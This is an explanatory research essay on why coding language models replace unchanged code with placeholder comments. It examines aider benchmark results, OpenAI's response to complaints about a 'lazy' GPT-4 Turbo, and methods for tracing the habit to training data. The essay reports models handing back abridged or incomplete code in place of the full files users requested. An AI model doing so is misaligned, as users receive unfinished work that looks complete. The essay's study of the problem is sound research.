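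A merging model might also allow a shorthand for moved code, which diffs lack. If a sketch puts `shipping_cost` in a new place with "original body here" under its first line, the merging model can still find the body in the old file and copy it. Jiang and colleagues' rules define placeholders in terms of code that corresponds to a place in the original, and they report no separate results for moves, so it is unclear how often this would work. If it did, aider's 89 refactoring tasks would be a good test of the channel explanation after all, because the model could correctly omit the method's body in a sketch but not in a SEARCH/REPLACE block or diff. Placeholders for new code would still be useless, since the merging model would have nothing to copy and would have to write the missing function itself.

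### What coding agents use now

Coding agents, programs that let a model read files, edit them and run commands in a loop, have mostly settled on exact text replacement for edits. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey based on the agents' source code, attributes this to a shared discovery that exact matching is more reliable than line numbers or unified diffs. Aider instead has 13 formats and chooses one according to the model. OpenCode also chooses by model, between text replacement and a patch format. Gemini CLI and Cline give the model one tool for writing whole files and another for replacing passages.

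*ChainSWE* (2026) uses a test format that allows both targeted edits and whole-file rewrites. A model that specialises in editing returns SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, and if it leaves the SEARCH half of a block empty, the REPLACE half overwrites the entire file. The model can therefore omit unchanged code correctly in any edit, but it can also overwrite 200 lines with an excerpt.

These choices are weak evidence about elision, because developers had other reasons to make them, such as cost, speed and failed edits. But they would make a drop in complaints about placeholders since 2023 hard to interpret. Agents now request whole-file output less often, so a model could be as likely as ever to omit unchanged code without anyone noticing.

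When a model still leaves out code in an edit, tolerant matching can make the omission more dangerous. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an editing tool that tries nine ways of finding the old passage, starting with an exact match. One relies on the first and last lines and accepts a loose resemblance in between. Suppose a model gives the first and last lines of `shipping_cost` as the passage to find, with the comment "... existing code ..." between them, and does the same in the replacement. An exact search would fail and the model would have to try again, but a tolerant search could find the whole function and replace its body with the comment.

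## Why do models trained on similar text elide at different rates?

Aider's results from 2024 suggest that models that learned from much the same text leave out code at different rates. If language models leave out code because programmers do, those rates should be about equal. Yet versions of the same model, released a few months apart, got very different scores on the 89 refactoring tasks that Gauthier had chosen to provoke laziness. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite fault and wrote too much.

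### From GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In January 2024, OpenAI released gpt-4-0125-preview, a GPT-4 Turbo update intended to be less lazy than the November version. Gauthier tested it for aider and judged it lazier, but it scored lower than the November model only with unified diffs. With SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, it scored higher. Since the ranking depended on the edit format, either a model's laziness varies with the format or the score doesn't measure laziness alone.

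GPT-4 Turbo with Vision came out in April, and in aider's post on the release Gauthier called it the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models "by a significant margin". It scored 62% on the ordinary Exercism exercises, just below the 63 to 66% of the other GPT-4 models, so it had not become much worse at coding in general. But it and the January model each completed about 30 tasks on aider's refactoring leaderboard, which therefore doesn't show a significant margin between them.

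| Model | Edit format | Tasks completed | Format used correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Unified diff | 50.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | Unified diff | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, April 2024 | Unified diff | 34.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | SEARCH/REPLACE | 62.9% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | SEARCH/REPLACE | 49.4% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | SEARCH/REPLACE | 64.0% | 76.4% |
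| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | SEARCH/REPLACE | 92.1% | 91.0% |

None of these figures counts elision comments, but the last two columns give a hint about why tasks failed. The August version of GPT-4o used the format correctly in 89.9% of tasks but completed only 49.4%, so in at least 40.5% (36 tasks) it failed despite writing well-formed edits. Leaving out part of a method would have that effect. The same subtraction gives at least 12 such tasks for the January GPT-4 Turbo. For the November version it gives none, so badly formed edits could account for every failure.

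The January model formatted its edits better than its predecessor but completed fewer tasks. That supports Gauthier's verdict better than the score alone does, although a model can also fail these tasks by leaving the old method in place or writing invalid Python. Some of the difference may be chance, since Gauthier's two runs of the November model differed by 9 tasks, while the November and January models differed by 15.

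Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote too much. Most models at the time could return at most about 4,000 tokens in one reply, and Gauthier reports in aider's *Sonnet is the opposite of lazy* (2024) that Sonnet regularly hit this limit in the middle of its code. When he let aider join several replies together, Sonnet's score rose from 55.1% to 64.0%, a gain of 8 tasks. Sonnet also quoted far more old code than it needed. When asked for a few small changes spread across a file, it often put almost the entire file into one SEARCH/REPLACE block, so Gauthier changed the prompt to ask for shorter edits.

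Sonnet often copied out unchanged code even though the edit format gave it a correct way to leave that code out. This is hard to explain if models omit code because programmers do, since Anthropic presumably trained Sonnet on forum answers and code reviews too.

### What OpenAI said about laziness

OpenAI acknowledged the complaints on December 8, 2023, in a post from ChatGPT's account on X. It wrote that it had not updated the model since November 11, that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", and that it was looking into a fix (OpenAI, 2023). In a follow-up post, reprinted by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI added that differences in behaviour could be subtle, might affect only some prompts, and might take customers and staff a long time to notice. It also said that nobody was suggesting the model had changed itself.

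Given these posts, the version released in November could still have been lazier than the one before it, and people could have taken a few weeks to agree that it was. More people were also using the new model. By late January, over 70% of requests from OpenAI's GPT-4 API customers had moved to GPT-4 Turbo, so complaints could have increased even if its behavior didn't change further.

Some users thought ChatGPT had learned from human writing that people slack off in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reports that one developer found the model's answers were 5% shorter when the prompt gave the month as December instead of May, but it calls the idea unproven. Even if the effect is real, it is much smaller than the shortfall in the complaint that started the forum thread, where ChatGPT returned less than half of a script. Another user replied to OpenAI's post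 that telling ChatGPT "I don't have fingers" made it return all the code. That fits the convention account, but Gauthier's scores fell when he tried a similar appeal.

The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reports that OpenAI also said in its thread that separate training runs can produce noticeably different models, even from the same datasets. OpenAI said the models can differ in personality, writing style, refusals, test results and political bias. It didn't mention omitted code, but a tendency to abbreviate would fit under writing style.

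Seven weeks later OpenAI released the January model. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) says this version does tasks like code generation more thoroughly and should reduce "laziness", meaning the model's failure to complete a task, but gives neither a cause nor a method. ChatGPT users heard about a fix on February 4, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "should now be much less lazy" (Fortune, 2024). Gauthier's tests don't entirely contradict OpenAI, because the January model improved on its predecessor in one of his two formats.

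### Can the convention account survive the variation?

OpenAI presented the January GPT-4 Turbo as an update, and it had little time after the complaints to pretrain a new model from scratch, so the November and January versions probably share most or all of their human text. If so, that text can't explain why one elides more than the other, and the likely sources of the difference are post-training and randomness in training.

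The variation is much weaker evidence about whether the habit started in pretraining or in post-training. A Semafor report gives some support to the idea that post-training changed only how often the model elided. According to the report, ChatGPT could evidently still do the work, since rephrasing the request was sometimes enough to get it. The same model could write either the complete file or the abridged one, and it wrote the abridged one too often.

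The convention account's first claim can still hold if pretraining supplies the habit of leaving out code and post-training sets how often it appears, but the account then explains less. Programmers didn't change how they write in the autumn of 2023, so their habits can't explain why complaints rose sharply then. And if the account is equally compatible with a Sonnet that writes code out in full and a GPT-4 Turbo that often omits it, a high rate of elision is not evidence for the account. It can still predict that a single model's placeholder comments should look like the ones programmers write, and that they should appear more often when the request resembles a forum question than when it resembles a source file.

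Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret because their models may not have been trained on similar text. For example, forums make up a much larger share of Comma's training data than of StarCoder2's. Under the convention account, a gap like that could explain part of the difference between Claude and GPT models, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the figures needed to test this.

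### Three rival causes

A model may have learned a limit on length. If the sample answers it was trained on rarely ran past a certain number of tokens, it might start to abbreviate whenever a reply was heading beyond that. Elision would then depend on the amount of code requested, whatever kind of document the model seemed to be continuing. The model would return a 50-line file whole even in a casual chat, and abridge a 2,000-line file even when the prompt looked like the inside of a code project. Under the convention account, elision would also be more common in long files, because people abbreviate those more, so the shrinking output that Mitra and colleagues observed fits both explanations. Separating them would require holding the length constant and varying the apparent kind of document. A technical cap on replies is not enough to teach such a limit, since Sonnet had the same 4,000-token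 cap as most other models and ran into it instead of abbreviating.

Raters may have preferred short answers. User tests could have had a similar effect. OpenAI has said that before a release it runs A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a model, and uses the results to decide whether the new version is better for real users. If those users favoured abridged replies, elision should appear only after post-training, and a model fresh from pretraining should hardly ever leave out code, even when it continues a forum answer. The convention account predicts that the same model would readily write elision comments there. OpenAI has not said which replies its users preferred.

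Programmers also save unfinished files with comments such as "TODO: handle refunds", and models learn from those files. In this case the model imitates a programmer's note to self rather than an excerpt for a reader who has the rest. If this explains elision, models should leave gaps in new code and word them as jobs still to do. They should also leave gaps inside source files, where the convention account expects the least elision, and telling the model that a program will save the reply should make no difference. Gauthier's example of what the GPT-4 Turbo previews wrote, "implement method here", sounds like such a note. The comment he quoted from the refactoring tasks, "include original method body", refers to code that already exists. One model could have learned both habits.

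### When Apple's researchers banned TODO comments

*ATHENA* (Beason, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, describes a prototype that uses GPT-4o to write iPhone apps, with a prompt that forbids one kind of placeholder. The user describes an app in a chat, and the system drafts a map of its screens, a list of the data it needs and a skeleton of each screen. The model then turns all of this into code in response to a single request, and a program unpacks the code into files.

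The researchers built ten apps this way and looked for places where the map linked one screen to another but the finished app did not. They found 40 such errors. In 22, the model had written a comment in place of the navigation code, and in another 14 the code was missing without a comment. They report that the placeholder comments appeared after they changed the system prompt to stop the model from inserting TODO comments.

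One reading is that GPT-4o had already been leaving out navigation code and marking the gap with a TODO, and the ban only changed the wording of the comment. Of the three explanations, unfinished work would fit this best, since the missing code was new and the original comment said TODO. This reading would also weaken any test that relies on wording, because one line in a system prompt could turn a comment that looks like a note to self into one that looks like an abbreviation.

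But Beason and colleagues mention the change in passing. They don't report how many TODO comments there were before the ban, how many gaps there were in total, or what else they changed in the prompt. The number of gaps could have fallen, risen or stayed the same, so the observation can't show that the model was bound to leave some kind of gap.

They suggest that GPT-4o had too little to learn from, because SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building screens, is fairly new and makes up a small share of training data. This may be part of the reason. Yet GPT-4o guessed elsewhere in the same apps, where it made 73 errors that stopped the code from compiling, many of them by using properties that don't exist. It also often wrote the surrounding navigation code and left out only the piece that triggers it.

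A simpler explanation may be the prompt. The skeletons given to GPT-4o describe in words what a button should do, without the code to do it. A model that turns such a skeleton into a program might keep the description as a comment, and the comments did appear where a tap was supposed to open another screen.

Length explains the placeholder comments poorly here. A model that abbreviated to save space should have done so most in the biggest apps, but the two apps with the most screens, 11 and 8, had one placeholder comment each. The five longest apps had 6 in total, and the five shortest had 16. Ten apps are too few to settle anything, though, and replacing code with a comment itself makes an app slightly shorter.

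The case also counts against the idea that models leave out code because the context suggests a human reader. GPT-4o had to return its code inside JSON for a program to unpack, and it still wrote placeholders. People also use placeholders when they write for other people. In their appendix, Beason and colleagues shorten an example of that JSON by putting "Complete SwiftUI implementation of HomeView..." where the code would be.

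### How common is elision in late 2026?

No published count of placeholder elision seems to exist for models released in 2026. The refactoring leaderboard, the obvious place to look, was last updated in April 2025, and its newest model is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The closest measure is the count of "lazy comments" on aider's leaderboard for 225 harder Exercism exercises in six programming languages. Its eight best entries date from June to August 2025 and cover GPT-5, o3, o3-pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, some at more than one setting. GPT-5 had 3 lazy comments at high reasoning effort, none at medium and 1 at low. The other five entries had none, for a total of 4 in 1,800 attempts across all eight, or 0.2%. On the 133 older exercises, GPT-4 Turbo had left code out of two or three, about 2%.

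This apparently large fall rests on a rough comparison. The leaderboard does not define a lazy comment. If it still counts only Python-style comments, it would miss those in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Rust, which start with two slashes. The exercises mostly test whether a model finishes new code, and all eight entries used a form of SEARCH/REPLACE block, so a model could do perfectly on them and still abridge a 2,000-line file in a chat.

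Results from 2026 suggest the same, though they measure different things. In Jiang and colleagues' merging test, leftover placeholders and other invalid output spoiled less than 1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's files. In August, the project behind the Ruby on Rails web framework (Ruby on Rails, 2026) published 63 scored runs for each of 12 current models. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 58 of its runs, so placeholders can have ruined at most 5. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in only 65%, so placeholders could have ruined far more of its runs.

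The project has also begun to study how each model works, including how often it runs the tests, how wordy its diffs are and where it puts comments. Its readers complain most often about the comments. The project does not track missing code.

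## Could the habit be traced to forum answers and documentation?

To investigate where a model's placeholder comments came from, researchers can search the training data for them, estimate which documents made them more likely, or change the data and train again. These methods are more direct than comparing finished assistants, which can't show where the comments came from. Nearly all of this work requires a model whose training data is public.

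### Counting the phrase

The simplest check is to see whether programmers write these comments mostly in forum answers and documentation. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that can count any phrase in trillions of tokens. The engine treats the whole corpus as one long string. Each token begins a suffix, the text from that token to the end, and the engine sorts all the suffixes and stores their starting positions in that order. Suffixes that begin with "rest of the code" are therefore next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. The engine finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, and the number of entries from one to the other is the count. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, finding each end takes about 40 halvings, and a count takes under 20 milliseconds on average.

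The public indexes include the Pile, a 2020 collection with text from GitHub and Stack Exchange. Its age is an advantage because people have posted a great deal of chatbot output online since late 2022, including placeholder comments. A count in recent text would therefore partly measure the behaviour it is meant to explain. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexes both the Pile and three copies of the web from January to March 2025. If "... existing code ..." turned out to be rare in the Pile and common in the 2025 copies, models and coding tools would be a likelier source of that wording than programmers.

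Their index works on raw bytes instead of tokens, which suits a search for punctuation and comment signs. Without those signs, a search for "the rest of the code" would also match ordinary sentences in forum questions, such as "the rest of the code works". Even "# Rest of the code" can be a Markdown heading, so someone would have to read a sample of the matches.

A total count of elision comments in the whole corpus wouldn't be very informative. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) attributes many stylistic quirks of models to a mismatch between the documents they learn from and the ones people ask for. Users mostly want explanations, so features of explanatory text appear far more often in replies than in the corpus. It would be more useful to know what share of forum answers with code contain an elision comment, and what share of source files do. Those figures could replace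 the invented 30% and 1% in the earlier example.

No one seems to have published such a count. If placeholder comments in the wordings that models use were much more common in forum answers and documentation than in source files, that would support the convention account. The account would be hard to defend if the comments were rare everywhere before 2022, or just as common in source files.

### Matching a reply to its training text

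*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that searches a model's training data for pieces of its reply. For the largest Olmo 2 assistant, that data is 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training. The tool finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur there word for word, keeps those with the rarest combination of words, and shows up to ten documents for each. In one case, it found a step from a model's solution to a competition problem verbatim in the model's post-training data.

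The tool would handle placeholder comments less well. A match can't run across a line break, so the tool would search for the comment without the function above it. It also keeps only the 23 rarest stretches of a 450-token reply, and "Rest of the code remains the same" consists of common words, so it could be dropped. If the comment were kept and had thousands of matches, the tool would show ten at random. Post-training text makes up 1.6 billion of the 4,611 billion tokens, so those ten could easily miss the sample answers that taught the model the habit. Querying the index directly and sorting every match by source and training stage would work better.

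Matches in forum answers about the asker's own code would be consistent with models having learned the habit from a convention among programmers, while matches mostly in post-training samples would suggest that the habit began later, in post-training. Neither result would be conclusive, since Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document need not have caused the output.

Software that traces generated code is more tolerant of small changes, such as renamed variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural search with an older plagiarism detector. But the detector first deletes comments, so it would discard the placeholder and compare only the code around it.

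### Estimating the influence of a document

Suppose a model writes an elision comment after the new version of `shipping_cost`. To find out whether a particular forum answer contributed, one could remove that answer, train the model again and see whether the comment became less likely. Nobody can afford to do this for every document. Influence functions estimate the result from the model that already exists:

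influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here *z* is the training document and *q* is the output. L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text high probability, and the gradient ∇L describes how the loss responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters. The score is high when the changes that make *z* more likely also make *q* more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Its inverse gives more weight to changes that barely raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

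Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to two Cohere models in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They scored 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to factual and mathematical questions. Stack Exchange appeared among the most influential documents for the mathematical answers ten times as often as its share of the data would predict, and other sources of code appeared twice as often.

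Forum text can therefore have an outsized effect on a model's answers, but the pattern was similar among the documents that made the answers *less* likely. A ranking like this for elision comments would show that forum text affects them, but not whether it makes them more or less likely overall. Ruis and colleagues also left out the fine-tuning data, so the same design could not detect a habit that began in post-training.

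Some evidence suggests that gradients can pick up style as well as content. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), researchers gave a model a sentence from a book, let it continue, and looked for the training passages behind the continuation. A gradient-based method did better than word matching. But the researchers didn't know which passages were responsible, so they assumed those passages would resemble the book in style.

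Other tests are less encouraging. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Under the Influence* (2026) by creating cases with a known answer. They filtered sentences with each of four grammatical patterns out of a corpus, and trained small models with and without those sentences. Then they took test sentences that only the model trained on the full corpus got right and looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores.

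For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the right pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although simple word matching got 100%. Many of the other sentences were loosely relevant, such as ones with "his" instead of "himself".

Their scoring method would work well for elision. They subtracted a document's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one, which cancels much of what the two sentences have in common. For `orders.py`, one would compare a document's influence on the elision comment with its influence on the next real line of code at the same point. Without that comparison, the top-scoring documents might just be about postage or Python.

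Redundancy is a more serious problem. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns that influence functions may miss training sentences that have an effect only as a group. Elision comments are a likely example, because if thousands of forum answers teach the same comment, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Researchers would have to add up the influence scores by source, then retrain without the whole group to check the result. The paper trained 270 models to validate its scores, but each had only 67 million parameters.

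Cost and undisclosed training data also limit the method. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) mentions only one study that had scored an entire pretraining corpus. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) used part of The Stack v2 in place of its models' undisclosed training data. That would be a poor substitute here because a collection of source code leaves out the forum answers that supposedly taught the habit.

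The convention account would gain support if forum answers and documentation strongly influenced the placeholder comment but not the next line of code. If unfinished source files influenced the comment most, models would more likely be imitating programmers' notes to themselves.

### Giving a base model four documents to continue

A base model has only been pretrained, so it has not yet picked up an assistant's habits. A researcher could test one by writing the same edit as a forum answer, a README (the file that introduces a software project), a source file and a patch. The researcher would stop each version at the same point and compare the probability that an elision comment comes next.

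The request to move `shipping_cost` into `postage.py` would work better than the one-line change to the postage rule, because an ordinary patch for a small change never requires copying unchanged code. With the move, all four documents can stop right after the function's first line in the new file, where its description and body should follow.

The quantity to compare is

log P(comment | document) − log P(next line of code | document)

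where P(comment) adds up the probabilities of many common wordings. A short comment has an advantage over a long line of code in any document, so the difference means little by itself. But that advantage should be about the same in all four versions and largely disappear when they are compared. If the comment were one-fiftieth as likely as the code in the forum answer and one five-thousandth as likely in the source file, the forum setting would have raised its relative odds a hundredfold.

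Models trained with source markers, such as StarCoder2, suit this test. *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on StarCoder2's predecessor, also lists separate markers for code before and after a change. A model from around that time would have seen little chatbot output.

The code has to be equally long in every version, because length itself may affect how often a model leaves code out. *LLMigrate* (2025), a paper on translating Linux kernel code into Rust, reports that GPT-4o left out code in 1.67% of cases below 200 lines and in 47.4% at about 700 lines. Translation changes practically every line, so a habit of skipping unchanged code doesn't readily explain that increase.

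If the convention account is right, the placeholder comment should be much more likely in the forum answer and the README than in the source file and the patch. Similar probabilities in all four would be evidence against it. If the comment were unlikely in all four but common after the same model was trained as an assistant, post-training would be the more likely cause.

The style of a prompt can strongly affect the length of a reply. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a data-extraction exercise. Tülu 3, an open assistant that had trained on exercises in this style with very short answers, then used 70% fewer tokens on average, often giving a single word without its working. Its accuracy fell by 14%. The comparison model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed. Tülu 3 had learned to be brief from one kind of document and applied the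 habit where it did harm, much as the convention account supposes, but those documents were part of its post-training.

### Removing text and training again

Training two models for comparison would give the strongest evidence. Both would get the same amount of text and the same post-training, but one model's training data would exclude forum answers and documentation. If that model left out much less code, the result would directly support the first claim of the convention account.

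A third model could be trained on the forum answers with only the elision comments deleted. This would separate the two habits that the account combines: showing only the relevant lines and marking the gap. If the third model returned excerpts without markers, it would have learned excerpting from the forum answers and omitted the comments because its training data had none.

The closest published experiments had other purposes. *The Stack* (2022) trained 350-million-parameter models on different selections of Python code and found that removing near-duplicates improved performance every time, but it did not compare kinds of document. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) continued pretraining on text from Stack Overflow, GitHub and other sites, but it masked all the code blocks, so its models never saw a placeholder comment inside one. The small models that Kandpal and colleagues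 trained on one source at a time would suit the question better.

If a model trained without forum answers still left out code, the result would be hard to interpret, because models can learn some things from loosely related text. In the largest models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained on their main corpus, removing sentences with words like "anymore" cut accuracy on the pattern those words follow from 86% to 54%, close to guessing. But removing the sentences that supported particular facts lowered accuracy on those facts by less than four points. A model without forum answers might still learn the habit from GitHub issues or the excerpts in Markdown files, so the result would be evidence against the forum and documentation explanation only if those were removed too.

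Post-training data is much smaller and easier to experiment with. The data for Tülu 3 includes about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", each answered with a correction of the false assumption. After training, the assistant also rejected a true assumption, that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. This mistake became less common when Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of the corrections or added questions with true assumptions.

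A few hundred of the collection's roughly 940,000 examples were enough to teach a form of answer but not when to use it. A few hundred sample replies with placeholders might similarly teach a model to leave out code without teaching it when to do so, regardless of what it had read on forums.

Someone could test this by removing such replies from Tülu 3's data and training again. Murray and colleagues have a tool that would help find them. It uses a language model to write short descriptions of every prompt and reply in the data, then finds the replies whose descriptions best match the unwanted behaviour and counts the features their prompts share. It might show, for example, that placeholders mostly follow requests to modify a long script.

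If elision nearly disappeared after the sample replies were removed, pretraining on forum answers could not be enough to cause it, though programmers might still be the indirect source of those replies. If elision hardly changed, it would look more likely to come from pretraining. Murray and colleagues removed only sample replies and did not repeat the later reinforcement learning, which they found can strengthen or weaken such habits.

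### Changing the reader in the prompt

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data or retrain the model, but they can vary its prompts. In an addressee test, every prompt contains the same file and the same request for the complete new version, and only a sentence about the reader changes.

A colleague differs from a program both in being a person and in being able to fill in the gaps. To tell which difference matters, the comparison also needs a colleague who doesn't have the original file. The table shows how common elision should be if the model follows the human convention with its conditions, if it is less strict when writing for people, or if it avoids long replies.

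| Reader named in the prompt | Follows the convention | Less strict with people | Avoids long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague who has the file and will merge the change | Common | Common | Common |
| Colleague who does not have the file | Rare | Common | Common |
| Program that overwrites the file | Rare | Rare | Common |

A model that had learned to write the comment but not when to use it could also produce equal rates in all three rows, so the test would need to be repeated with prompts that resemble a forum post and prompts that resemble a code project. Even a perfect match with the first column would not show where the model learned to consider the reader, because post-training could also teach that.

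Telling the model that a program will read its output might work only because it adds emphasis, so the test needs a control prompt with an equally firm request for the full file but no mention of a reader. The prompt's wording also matters. When Murray and colleagues looked for misplaced habits in Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, they checked the prompts they found by rewriting each one 20 times and collecting 100 replies to every version.

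Short files would require far more replies to test than long ones. At the rate *LLMigrate* reports for about 700 lines, roughly 60 replies per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. At its rate for code under 200 lines, the same test would require about 2,800 replies per condition.
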